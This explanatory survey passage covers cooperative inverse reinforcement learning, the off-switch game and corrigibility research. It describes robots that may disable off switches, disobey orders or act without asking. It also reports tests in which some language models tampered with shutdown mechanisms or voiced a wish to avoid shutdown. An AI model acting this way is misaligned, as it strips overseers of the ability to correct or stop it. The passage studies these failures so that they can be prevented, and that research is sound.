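Before play starts, the layout of the room and the value of the vase are drawn at random. The owner sees that the value is 3,000, while the robot knows only how likely each value was. Both look at the room and choose an action. The robot puts away a toy, and the owner spends the minute moving the vase back from the edge of its table. Both players receive the same reward, 10 points for the toy minus 1 for the owner's minute, and each sees what the other did. Then the next round begins.

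The robot can learn from the owner's move. If it assumes that she would move a vase worth 3,000 points with 80% probability and one worth 3 points with 10% probability, seeing her move the vase raises its belief that the vase is worth 3,000 points from 50% to about 89% (0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1)). Under the definition, the robot can base its actions on past situations and actions but not on past rewards, so it cannot infer θ from those rewards.

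The human teaches and the robot learns because both receive more reward when the robot is better informed, although the rules don't require either to do so. Economists study a similar relationship between employers and employees, but an employee has her own interests, so the employer has to find the right incentives. The robot in CIRL has no interests of its own, so the only problem is that it lacks information.

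Fern and colleagues had already published a model in 2014 of an assistant that doesn't know its user's goal, but they treated the user as part of the environment. CIRL made the user a second player, who can choose her actions partly for what the robot will learn from them.

### Why a belief is all the robot has to remember

A solution to the game is a pair of policies, one for each player, and the best pair has the highest expected total reward. Finding the best pair is usually extremely hard when team members see different things, because each has to consider what the other may have seen, what the other thinks she has seen, and so on. General methods for such problems can take time that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the problem.

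CIRL is easier because the players share all information except θ. The paper's main theorem uses this to turn the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a planning problem for a single decision-maker who cannot see the whole situation. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), gives the proof. It introduces an imaginary coordinator who sees everything both players see but does not know θ. In each round the coordinator gives the robot an action and the human a rule, such as "move the vase if it is worth 3,000 points, and otherwise sit down". The human applies the rule to the value that only she knows.

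Such a coordinator could reproduce any pair of policies. The players could also follow any coordinator without hearing from it, by working out what it would say. The coordinator's best plan therefore gives the best pair of policies. The coordinator's problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states, so 1,000 room layouts and two possible vase values give 2,000 hidden states.

The robot therefore needs to know only the current state and its belief, which is the probability it gives to each θ, to play optimally. If two different histories leave the room in the same state and the robot's belief at 89%, the same plan is best from then on. After watching its owner for a year, the robot could store everything relevant it had learned about the vase as one number. The human needs this number too, but in theory she can calculate it, because she knows the robot's initial belief and has seen everything the robot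 has seen.

### Paperclips and staples

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a two-move game to show that a human can gain by teaching the robot. A paperclip is worth x to the human and a staple is worth 1 − x, where x (θ in the paper) lies between 0 and 1. The robot initially considers every value of x equally likely. The human first makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot watches, then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

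The robot's move is simpler to analyse because the robot will learn nothing more. According to another of the paper's theorems, it should then act as if x were the average of its belief. For example, if it knew only that x was between 0 and 1/3, it would treat x as 1/6. By the same theorem, a robot can have reason to be careful with a vase that is probably cheap. If the robot gives a 1% chance to 3,000 points and a 99% chance to 3 points, the average is about 33 points, which justifies even a ten-minute detour.

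Suppose the human makes whatever is worth most to her at that moment, as if there were no robot. The paper calls this an expert demonstration. Two staples are worth 2(1 − x), one of each is worth 1, and two paperclips are worth 2x. She makes two staples if x is below 0.5, two paperclips if it is above 0.5, and one of each only if x is exactly 0.5.

A robot that expects an expert will take two staples to mean that x is below 0.5, with an average of 0.25. It will then make 90 staples, which are worth 67.5 on average, rather than 50 of each, which are worth 50. If it sees one of each, it will conclude that x is 0.5 and make 50 of each, since 90 of one kind would be worth only 45.

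A human who can predict these responses should count the robot's output as well as her own:

| Human makes | Robot makes | Total value | Total if x = 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 90 staples | 92(1 − x) | 46.92 |
| 1 of each | 50 of each | 51 | 51 |
| 2 paperclips | 90 paperclips | 92x | 45.08 |

She should switch from two staples to one of each at the point where their totals are equal:

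92(1 − x) = 51, so x = 41/92 ≈ 0.446

In the same way, she should switch to two paperclips where 92x = 51, which gives x = 51/92 ≈ 0.554. An expert with x = 0.49 would make two staples, worth 1.02 to her, if she considered only her own output. Making one of each loses her 0.02. The robot then makes a mixture worth 50 to her instead of staples worth 45.9, a gain of 4.1.

The robot has no reason to change its behaviour in response, so the human's policy and the robot's policy are each the best response to the other. If the human makes one paperclip and one staple, the robot can now infer that x is between 0.446 and 0.554, but the average is still 0.5. If the human makes two staples, the average is now about 0.22, so the robot should still make 90 staples.

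An expert demonstration is therefore not always the best way to teach a robot, even one that assumes the demonstration is expert. The benefit of a different demonstration is small in this example, though. Only 11% of the possible preferences lie between the two cut-offs, and the average total over all preferences rises from 69 to about 69.3.

### Good and bad lessons on a map

The benefit was much larger in the paper's experiment, a simulated navigation task on a grid. For the first half of the game, the human steers a robot, starting from the middle of the map. The robot then starts from a random square and has to collect as much reward as it can by itself. The reward of a square depends on how close it is to 3 or 10 fixed points. Each point has a weight between −1 and 1, which the robot doesn't know. Points with positive weights raise the reward of nearby squares, and points with negative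 weights lower it.

An expert demonstrator goes straight to the square with the highest reward and stays there, which teaches the robot where that square is but little else. The instructive demonstrator follows a different rule. It picks the path with the highest value of

(reward along the path) − η × (mismatch)²

Here the mismatch is the difference between this path's features and the average features the robot would expect from someone with the true reward function. The number η sets how much teaching counts relative to reward. In the paper's illustration, the instructive path visits both areas of high reward and gives the robot a much more accurate picture of the map.

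Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested both demonstrators on 500 random sets of weights. The thesis gives the averages. Regret is the reward that the robot misses because it doesn't know the true weights, and lower numbers are better in every column:

| Demonstration | Regret, 3 points | Regret, 10 points | Error in inferred reward, 3 points | Error in inferred reward, 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
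| Expert | 11.3 | 16.1 | 9.7 | 15.3 |
| Instructive | 0.2 | 4.3 | 1.0 | 13.3 |

With three points, instruction almost eliminated the regret. With ten, it reduced regret by nearly three-quarters, even though the inferred reward function was only slightly more accurate. The robot can apparently do well if it learns just the parts of the reward function that affect its choices. However, both demonstrators were programs, and the instructive one knew how the robot would interpret its path, which a real teacher would have to guess.

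A follow-up experiment varied how closely the robot expected the human to follow the best path. Regret was lowest when the robot expected a moderately noisy human. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from it, but one that expects perfection also misses a lot of information, because many reward functions have the same best path.

In the vase example, a robot that expects perfect choices cannot tell from the owner's week of daily detours whether the vase is worth 3 points or 3,000. A robot that expects lapses, especially when little is at stake, might give her a 73% chance of taking the detour on any one day if the vase is worth 3 points, and almost 100% if it is worth 3,000. Seven detours in a row would then have a probability of only 11% if the vase is worth 3 points, so seeing them raises the robot's probability that it is worth 3,000 from 50% to 90%.

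### Two players who never agreed on a code

A more basic limit is that the main theorem relies on planning for both players at once to find the best pair of policies, as if someone could program the human as well as the robot. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this clearly infeasible in reality. They also warn that the POMDP may still be very hard to solve, though it is far easier than the general problem.

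*Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment* (Fisac, Gates and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the coordination problem with two buttons. A human wants either a red or a blue object and can press a red or a blue button. It seems natural to press red for red, but if she expects the robot to bring the blue object when she presses red, she should press blue for red, and the robot should then bring the red object. Either code works perfectly if both players follow it, but if they follow different codes, the robot brings the wrong object every time.

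The players can also get stuck without a code. If the human presses buttons at random and the robot ignores them, the robot will be right half the time, and neither player can improve on this by changing alone. Hadfield-Menell proves in the thesis that CIRL games can have such inferior equilibria. Finding the best pair of policies is therefore not enough, because the human and the robot also have to settle on the same pair.

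### A human who teaches imperfectly

Fisac and colleagues hoped to make coordination easier by basing the human's policy on research into how people teach. They call a human pedagogic if she chooses actions partly to inform the robot, and a robot pragmatic if it interprets her actions with this in mind. People do the same in conversation. If someone asks whether you fed the cat and the dog, and you answer "I fed the cat", they will assume you didn't feed the dog.

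The human in this model also makes mistakes. Let Q be the result that the team can expect if she takes a certain action. She then chooses the action with a probability proportional to

exp(βQ)

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. For example, one action might give a 90% chance of the right meal and another a 50% chance. With β = 5 she picks the better one 88% of the time, and with β = 1 only 60% of the time.

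This is circular, because Q depends on how the robot will interpret the action, and the right interpretation depends on Q. Fisac and colleagues solve the game backwards from the end of the task. At each step, they look for a choice rule and an interpretation that are consistent with each other. They assume the human can estimate the robot's belief, and they treat her errors as part of the noise.

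In the test game ChefWorld, a human wants soup, but the robot initially believes that she wants salad. Both dishes need chopped tomatoes and toasted bread, but only salad needs spinach. The human waits on her second turn, whichever kind of robot she is working with. A robot using standard IRL learns too little from this and fails to make soup. A pragmatic robot infers that someone who wanted salad would have chopped the spinach by now, and it switches to soup.

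With four recipes, the simulated teams prepared the right one in the following percentage of games:

| | β = 1 | β = 2.5 | β = 5 | No mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard IRL | 24 | 38 | 46 | 71 |
| Pragmatic robot, pedagogic human | 29 | 70 | 97 | 100 |

These figures show what the team can achieve when the robot has the right model of the human, but not whether people fit that model.

### A faster algorithm

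The games were small because the coordinator has so many rules to choose from. A rule assigns a human action to every possible θ, so the number of combinations of a rule and a robot action is

|Aᴴ|^|Θ| × |Aᴿ|

With three ingredients, each player has four possible actions, including waiting. Six recipes then give 4⁶ × 4 = 16,384 combinations for a single step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to skip almost all of them. Planning works backwards, so at each step the algorithm already has the robot's plan for responding to every human action. The human knows θ, which means that the algorithm can calculate her best action for each θ directly instead of trying every rule. If s is the situation together with θ, the value of a robot plan σ is

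V(s, σ) = R(s) + γ × max over aᴴ of [expected V(s′, what σ prescribes after aᴴ)]

and only the robot's four actions remain to compare. If an average weighted by the human's probabilities replaces the maximum, the same method works for a human who makes mistakes.

With two ingredients and three recipes, the old method took 395 seconds and the new one took 0.11 seconds. The old method ran out of memory with four recipes, while the new one handled six recipes in a third of a second. Seven years later, *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) still reported that researchers had explored assistance games only in simple settings.

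In the larger games, the human sometimes taught the robot in unexpected ways. In one game, a sandwich needs one portion of meat and two of bread, and a soup needs one of meat, one of bread and two of tomatoes. The robot starts with the meat. A human who ignores the robot's uncertainty picks at random among the ingredients her recipe needs. If she picks bread, the robot's belief that she wants a sandwich rises only from 50% to 60%. In the best solution, she makes tomatoes if she wants soup and does nothing if she wants a sandwich. Waiting would be pointless if she were cooking alone, but here it shows the robot that she wants a sandwich. It doesn't delay the meal, because they can each prepare a portion of bread in the next round.

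Malik and colleagues also paired different simulated humans with different robots. When the human taught, the team succeeded in more than 90% of games on average. When she didn't, it succeeded in about 70%, or 40% if she also made mistakes. Most of the benefit in this test came from the human's half of the solution, and the robot's model of her mattered much less. An ordinary IRL robot that expected a rational human did as well on average as the robots that expected a teacher, and it succeeded every time with a human who taught perfectly.

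In a pilot study, 12 people cooked with both kinds of virtual robot and knew which one was built to expect teaching. Across all tasks, the CIRL robot's advantage was too small to rule out chance. It was clearly better only in the hardest version, which had five recipes. Ten of the 12 people preferred it. Many said they behaved much the same way with both robots, and one described choosing ingredients to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible. This suggests that some people teach without special training, although ten of the participants had a technical background.

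### Is it safe to expect a teacher?

A robot that expects a teacher draws stronger conclusions from what the human does, which is a problem if the human isn't teaching. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, give the example of a robot that wants to know whether it may walk on the grass. A literal human, who takes any good path, always uses the pavement if the grass is forbidden and half the time if it is allowed. If a robot expects this and starts out thinking a ban is 50% likely, seeing her on the pavement raises that probability to two-thirds. A teacher would always walk on the grass if it was allowed, so a robot that expects a teacher will be certain of a ban, even if the human just happened to take the pavement.

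Milli and Dragan prove that a literal robot with a teaching human does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal human, whatever the task. Their proof starts with a literal human and a literal robot, which expects such a human. Making the robot pragmatic, so that it expects a teacher, cannot raise the team's score, because the literal robot was already the best response to this human. If the human becomes a teacher instead and the robot stays literal, the score cannot fall, because she chooses her lessons for that robot.

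They then used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of safe and dangerous tiles. Some only tried to score points, and others knew that a learner would watch them. The literal robot did at least as well as the pragmatic one even with the people who were trying to teach, though the difference there was not statistically significant. Milli and Dragan suspect that people vary in how much they teach, and that this hurts the pragmatic robot more. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey of the field, raises the similar objection that people will not always play their half of the best pair of policies. The survey also describes work on finding the robot's best response to more realistic human behaviour.

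Fisac has since defended the pragmatic robot. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) analyses a task in which a human and a robot build one of two shapes from blocks. One block already stands on another, and each player adds one more. The low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top.

Suppose the robot knows that 20% of people want the low shape. A human who wants it puts her block at the side. A literal robot expects someone who wanted the tall shape to do the same half the time, so its belief in the low shape rises only to one-third, and it completes the tall shape by putting its block on top. She also gets the tall shape if she puts her own block on top, so she can't get the low one. More generally, if the robot's initial belief in the low shape is b, a block at the side can raise it to at most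 2b/(1 + b), however rational the robot assumes her to be.

A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted the tall shape would have put her block on top to avoid confusion. It takes a block at the side to mean the low shape and is right whenever the human follows this code. If a literal human wants the tall shape, however, she will put her block at the side half the time and get the wrong shape. The success rates are then:

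| | Literal robot | Pragmatic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Literal human | 80% | 60% |
| Teaching human | 80% | 100% |

The numbers fit Milli and Dragan's theorem, so the two papers do not contradict each other. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac value the pragmatic robot because it lets a human who knows the code get either shape, whatever the robot believed at first. That helps regular users, but a newcomer may do better with the literal robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's fast method also works only in games where the human can signal every goal without losing reward.

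### Learning a code through practice

A robot that doesn't know the human's code at first might learn it over time. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), which Russell co-authored, studies a human and an assistant who play the same short game many times without planning together. In each round the human has a preference that the assistant cannot see. She acts, the assistant responds, and both receive the reward. Unlike the robot in the original game, this assistant can learn from past rewards.

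The human's algorithm computes a good joint plan from her past preferences and follows her half of it, changing the plan only rarely. This gives the assistant time to learn by trial and error which responses earn the most. Over many rounds, their average reward is guaranteed to approach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. Halving the remaining shortfall may take 16 times as many rounds. If the players start with a shared code that links the human's actions to the assistant's policies, halving the shortfall takes only about four times as many.

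No algorithm with a practical running time can guarantee more than 63% in every such game, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. This limit applies even to a central planner who controls both players, so it comes from the difficulty of the planning problem. Particular games may be much easier. The guarantee requires the human to follow her algorithm too, and assumes that her preferences do not change in response to what the assistant does.

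## Why uncertainty can make a robot accept being switched off

If an owner fails to teach her robot what she wants, she can still switch it off, provided the robot lets her. It may not, because being off would keep it from achieving almost any goal. This gives it a reason to protect its switch even if it has no survival instinct. As Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used a small CIRL game to find out when a robot that doesn't know the human's reward function has a reason to leave the switch alone.

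### The game

The robot has a plan that is worth U to the human. She knows U, and the robot has only probabilities for it. The robot moves first and has three options:

- act at once and bypass the human, for example by disabling the switch, which is worth U
- switch itself off, which is worth 0
- announce the plan and wait, so that she can either allow it (U) or switch the robot off (0)

Suppose the household robot could throw away a pile of old papers. It assigns a 60% chance to the papers being waste, in which case a clear table is worth 10 points to the owner, and a 40% chance to her needing them for her taxes, in which case losing them is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the owner will let it throw away waste but stop it from throwing away tax records, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points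 on average.

The same reasoning works for any plan. A rational human allows the plan when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting always yields the larger of U and 0. That is never less than U and never less than 0, and the same must hold for the averages:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the value of waiting, and the right side is the value of the better alternative. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. Even a robot that is 90% sure the papers are waste should wait, since acting is worth 7 points and waiting is worth 9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a theorem that free information never makes a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

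The argument depends on the human's choice being connected to U. If she tossed a coin, waiting would be worth −1, half of −2, which is less than switching off is worth. Similarly, a robot has no reason to preserve a switch that could be triggered at random, for example by lightning. An earlier approach, by Soares and colleagues in 2015, adjusted the robot's utility function instead. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this at best made the robot indifferent between disabling the switch and switching itself off.

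### How many mistakes the robot will tolerate

Now suppose the owner gives the wrong answer with probability e, whatever the papers are. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 20 × e = 6 − 14e

and the robot compares this with its alternatives:

| Robot's probability that the papers are waste | Acting | Waiting | Waiting is best if e is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 − 14e | 43% |
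| 90% | 7 | 9 − 11e | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 − 10.1e | 2% |

Above the limit, the robot in the first row switches itself off, and the other two throw the papers away without asking. A more confident robot tolerates fewer human mistakes, and one that is completely certain of U defers only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that uncertainty is necessary for deference if the human is not fully rational.

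A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assumed that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers every pattern of beliefs and errors and shows that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

Sometimes the robot is right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a self-driving car that takes a toddler to preschool alone and obviously shouldn't give the child an off switch. But even a competent adult who rarely makes mistakes can be too unreliable for the robot to defer to. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, describes an assistant that may book an expensive hotel. It believes that the booking is worth between −10 and 90 points to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40 points, and asking first has an expected value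 of 40.5 if the user always answers correctly, so an error rate of about 1.2% is enough to make the assistant book without asking. Real answers are probably less reliable than that, since software mishears people, and people sometimes lie about what they want, even to themselves.

Neth also finds a flaw in the comparison with free information. Someone who receives information can still choose freely afterwards, but a robot that defers has to accept the answer. At an error rate of 2%, the assistant would book the hotel whatever its user said, so it would lose nothing by listening to her, but it would lose by letting her decide.

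Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it then couldn't tell which plans were worth proposing. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many plans to choose from. Asking also takes up the owner's time. In the second row of the table, waiting for a perfect human is worth only 2 points more than acting, so the robot wouldn't ask if interrupting her took away 3 points.

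### When the robot has nothing left to learn

In the game, the robot can learn about U only from the human's decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources of information might disable the switch, consult them and then decide for itself. If the household robot could learn from the owner's email whether she needs the papers, blocking the switch and reading the email would be worth 6 points no matter how often she errs. Waiting would be worth only 5.3 points if she errs 5% of the time.

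This would do the owner no harm if the robot had the right idea of what she might want. The MIRI article *Problem of fully updated deference* considers an AI whose idea is wrong. The AI starts with several theories of what people value and updates them on the evidence. Once it expects to learn nothing more, it maximises the average of the remaining theories as if it had a fixed goal, and it no longer has any reason to defer. A capable AI can predict this, so it has a reason from the start to stop people from using its off switch.

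For example, suppose the designers allowed for only two possibilities, waste and tax records, but the papers are old love letters. The email shows that the owner has finished her taxes, so the robot becomes certain that the papers are waste. When she lunges for the switch, it concludes that she is making a mistake. Watching her for another year would not change this conclusion, because the robot cannot consider that the papers might be something else.

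*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a blog post, describes a more extreme example, in which an AI wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. People can offer it only better information about the colour in return for shutting down, so it asks them which colour they like and carries on. The post also includes a short debate between Russell and Yudkowsky. Russell objected that the AI could become sure of such a goal only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He thought a small error would be tolerable, because an AI whose goal deprived people of 0.1% of the possible benefit would probably still do far better than people could by themselves. He also used the off-switch game to argue that, unless the AI is certain people will allow it to continue observing, it should ask about that too.

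Yudkowsky replied that an AI stops investigating when more evidence isn't worth the effort of gathering it, which can happen while it is still uncertain. He expected that every learning rule anyone knew how to write down would leave the AI with an average goal far from human values. According to the post, the disagreement is about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model that no evidence can correct. Russell's answer describes what good starting probabilities would achieve. But people most need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake, and designers can get the starting probabilities wrong too.

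### A plus sign in the wrong place

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) gives an example in which one programming error makes a robot disregard a human's orders. The robot can choose a safe plan worth 1 point or a risky plan that is equally likely to be worth 2 points or −50. The human knows the risky plan's true value and gives orders that the robot may follow or ignore. But in 10% of cases, the programmers have typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign, and the robot believes the risky plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are greater than 1, so it chooses the risky plan whatever she orders.

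In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, she loses 50 points, which lowers her average by 2.5. Even if she earned the maximum of 2 points in every other case, her average would be −0.6. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot can decide whether to obey it. The faulty robot is uncertain only about how good the risky plan is, so a command to shut down gives it no reason to stop.

The result improves if the programmers hard-wire the robot to obey the shutdown command. The human can then order the safe plan, earn 1 point from each working robot and shut down the faulty ones, for an average of 0.9. But this fails if a faulty robot can avoid the situation in which the switch works. Carey therefore tries rewarding the robot for being shut down. If the reward is large, working robots shut down too and produce nothing. If the reward exactly equals what the robot would otherwise expect to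 earn, the robot leaves the switch alone when avoiding it would bring a slight loss, but avoids it when that would bring a slight gain, such as the spare parts it could get by dismantling the switch.

Carey recommends a small, simple shutdown module, ideally with formally verified code, that can override the rest of the system. Carey also recommends giving the robot some slight reason to keep the module. Designers would still have to create that reason, but they would no longer need to get the entire reward function and all the starting probabilities right. Carey thinks it quite feasible to describe such a system within CIRL, so the criticism is of relying on uncertainty alone.

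### The price of obedience

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) compared a robot that simply does as it is told with one that uses a person's orders to infer her preferences and then does what it thinks she would like best. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human is perfectly rational. With anyone else, the robot can do better by occasionally disobeying. The less rational she is, the more the robot eventually gains from this, but it also takes longer to learn from her, because her orders are worse evidence of what she wants.

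These results assume the robot has the right model of the human. In simulations, robots whose models left out some things the human cared about disobeyed too often, and sometimes did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included irrelevant things were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than a blindly obedient one. Suppose the household robot knows that its owner likes clean floors and quick work, but has no concept of noise. The baby is asleep nearby, so she tells the robot to use a broom, which is slower and cleans less well. The robot sees no reason for the order, so it assumes she has made a mistake and starts the vacuum cleaner.

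Milli and colleagues suggest a test for such gaps. The robot obeys the first ten orders, for example, and checks how often it would have done the same by its own reasoning. If its own choices often differ from the orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. This helped in the simulations, but Carey points out that the test would miss some errors. A robot that cannot tell two actions apart will calculate that it has predicted its owner's orders perfectly, even if one of the actions is shutting down and it always does the other. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better.

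### What the human doesn't know

In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows, and U as well. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, give each of them some private information. In their main example, an AI assistant has a piece of code that will delete some files. The code suits either the old or the new version of the human's operating system. Only the assistant knows which version the code is for, and only the human knows which version she has. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has the following values:

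| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| She has the old version | +3 | −5 |
| She has the new version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, she learns nothing about the code from its question. With the old version, running the code would be worth −1 on average, so she refuses. With the new version, it would be worth 2, so she agrees. Over all four cases, the average is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.

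They can do better if the assistant runs old-version code without asking and asks only about new-version code. She then knows that any code it asks about is the new version, so she can refuse exactly when it would crash her computer. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75, and no other pair of policies does as well. The best plan for both of them is for the assistant to sometimes run code without asking her, even though it has exactly her goals and she makes no mistakes.

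If the human knows everything that the assistant knows, or the assistant can tell her all of it, there is always a best plan in which it defers every time. But Garber and colleagues found that giving her more information, though not all of it, can make the assistant defer less. Their example is a variant with three versions of the operating system. If she knows only the first digit of her version number, the best plan is for the assistant to always ask. If she knows the whole number, the best plan is for it to ask about only one of the two kinds of code. The average value rises from 1 to 1.33, so she benefits even though the assistant defers less. Letting the assistant send a short message before it acts can have the same effect.

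This makes it harder to judge a system by whether it asks permission, since a helpful assistant may have a good reason not to. It also means designers who want an AI never to interfere with its off switch may have to make it less useful.

### Deference without uncertainty

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) divides an agent's objective into five parts with a strict order of priority: deference, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding large side effects, and the task itself. Because the task comes last, success at it can never make up for ignoring the switch. The paper proves that such an agent accepts shutdown in a single round of the partially observable game. For longer tasks, it proves only a limit on the probability of failure, which depends on how accurately the agent has learned each part.

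*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) changes the agent's goal instead. At each step, the agent predicts how much reward each action would bring if it could block any change to its goals at no cost, then takes the action with the highest prediction. Actually blocking a change would gain it nothing, because the predictions already assume that it can. The method produced the intended behaviour in simple grid worlds and in language models given the goal in their prompt.

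The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent will reliably prevent its shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) re-examines this result. Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between a longer and a shorter run. Such an agent wouldn't need to be uncertain about its goal, as *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) stays closer to CHAI's approach. It treats shutdown as a special kind of assistance game, in which the human's message to the robot includes a command about whether to shut down.

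### Language models and the off switch

The off-switch theorem describes an agent that has explicit beliefs about what people want and chooses whatever has the highest expected value for them. Neth says that nothing in the transformer, the standard design for language models, obviously corresponds to such a rule. The 2022 blog post makes a similar point about training, which has no natural place to add uncertainty about the goal. Russell replied that this is a problem only for deep learning, and that future systems may combine deep learning with parts that are easier to program. So far, the theorem is a reason to try to build such a system, but it doesn't predict how today's models will behave.

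Some models resist being switched off in tests. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026), a paper about a small language model, reviews the evidence. Perez and colleagues (2023) gave models questionnaires, and those with more RLHF training expressed a stronger wish to avoid shutdown. Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave leading models an unfinished task and tools that let them tamper with a shutdown mechanism, and some tampered with it. This fits Russell's remark about the coffee, although the small-model paper cautions, about its own test, that choosing to keep running doesn't prove that a model has a motive to preserve itself.

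Neither experiment tests the theorem, because neither used models designed to treat a shutdown as evidence about what people want. A direct test would compare two systems that differ only in whether they are uncertain about their reward function, and give both the same chance to disable the switch.

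## Learning values from people who make mistakes

A robot that defers to its owner can still misread her values, because most of its evidence about them comes from her actions. In *Long-Term and Short-Term Challenges to Ensuring the Safety of AI Systems*, Steinhardt pointed out that people often act immorally, so a system that naively learned values from their actions would not arrive at their ideal long-term values. People may also fail to do something they care about, such as curing cancer in Russell's example, because they don't know how.

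This is the weakly supervised problem on Steinhardt's list. The robot sees only its owner's actions, and from them it has to infer both what she values and how she gets from her values to her actions.

### From a choice to a belief about values

Suppose the household robot has to find out whether its owner values biscuits or fruit more as an evening snack. It starts with hypotheses about her reward function and a probability for each. To keep the sums short, suppose there are only two hypotheses, each with a 50% chance. Either biscuits are worth one point more to her than fruit, or fruit is worth one point more than biscuits.

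A reward function doesn't predict behaviour by itself, so the robot also needs a model of how people choose. From this model it calculates the likelihood of each hypothesis, which is the probability of the observed choices if that hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule then gives the updated belief:

P(R | choices) ∝ P(choices | R) × P(R)

In other words, the robot multiplies each starting probability by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%.

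Most researchers use the noisy-choice model, which they also call Boltzmann rationality. It makes the probability that a person picks option a proportional to exp(βR(a)). Fisac and colleagues used the same kind of rule for their imperfect teacher, and a higher β again means fewer mistakes. If one of two options is better by d points, she picks it with probability

1 ÷ (1 + exp(−βd))

With β = 1, she picks the better option 73% of the time if the gap is one point and 99% of the time if it is five points. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) defends the model by arguing that people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, though the model does not capture every nuance of human choice.

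The formula contains β and the rewards only as a product. If one person cares ten times as much as another but is ten times as careless, both will therefore make the same choices, and the robot cannot tell the two people apart. Researchers often avoid the problem by fixing β in advance.

### One week, two conclusions

The owner takes biscuits every evening from Monday to Friday, although the fruit bowl is next to the tin. On Saturday her shopping list has room for only one of the two, and she writes down fruit.

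Under the noisy-choice model with β = 1, the robot counts five choices for biscuits and one for fruit. It becomes 98% sure that she values biscuits more, and treats the shopping list as a slip. But suppose it instead uses a model of temptation, in which she chooses biscuits within reach as if they were worth three points more to her than they are. Temptation has no effect when she writes the list.

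| Model of her choices | Hypothesis | Chance of biscuits on one evening | Chance of fruit on the list | Belief after the week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | Biscuits worth more | 73% | 27% | 98% |
| Noise only | Fruit worth more | 27% | 73% | 2% |
| Noise and temptation | Biscuits worth more | 98% | 27% | 39% |
| Noise and temptation | Fruit worth more | 88% | 73% | 61% |

Under the temptation model, the five evenings are weak evidence of what she values, because she would probably take the biscuits either way. The list therefore outweighs all five evenings. Although both robots watched the same week, the one using the temptation model will put the tin in a cupboard and the other will refill it.

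The noisy-choice model goes wrong here because it treats every mistake as an independent slip, so observing more evenings would only make the robot more certain that she values biscuits. In this case her behaviour helps somewhat in choosing a model, because the whole week of choices is about 11 times as probable under the temptation model as under noise alone.

### Temptation and false beliefs

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) builds mistakes like these into the inference. The program assigns probabilities to many possible people, who differ in what they value, what they believe, how noisily they choose and how they weigh the future. It then updates its estimates of all four together. The Future of Life Institute helped fund the work.

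They modeled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of anything d days away by 1 + kd. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow counts as only $55 today, so a person takes $100 now instead. But $100 in 30 days counts as $3.23 and $110 in 31 days as $3.44, so she plans to wait for the $110, then takes the $100 when the 30th day comes.

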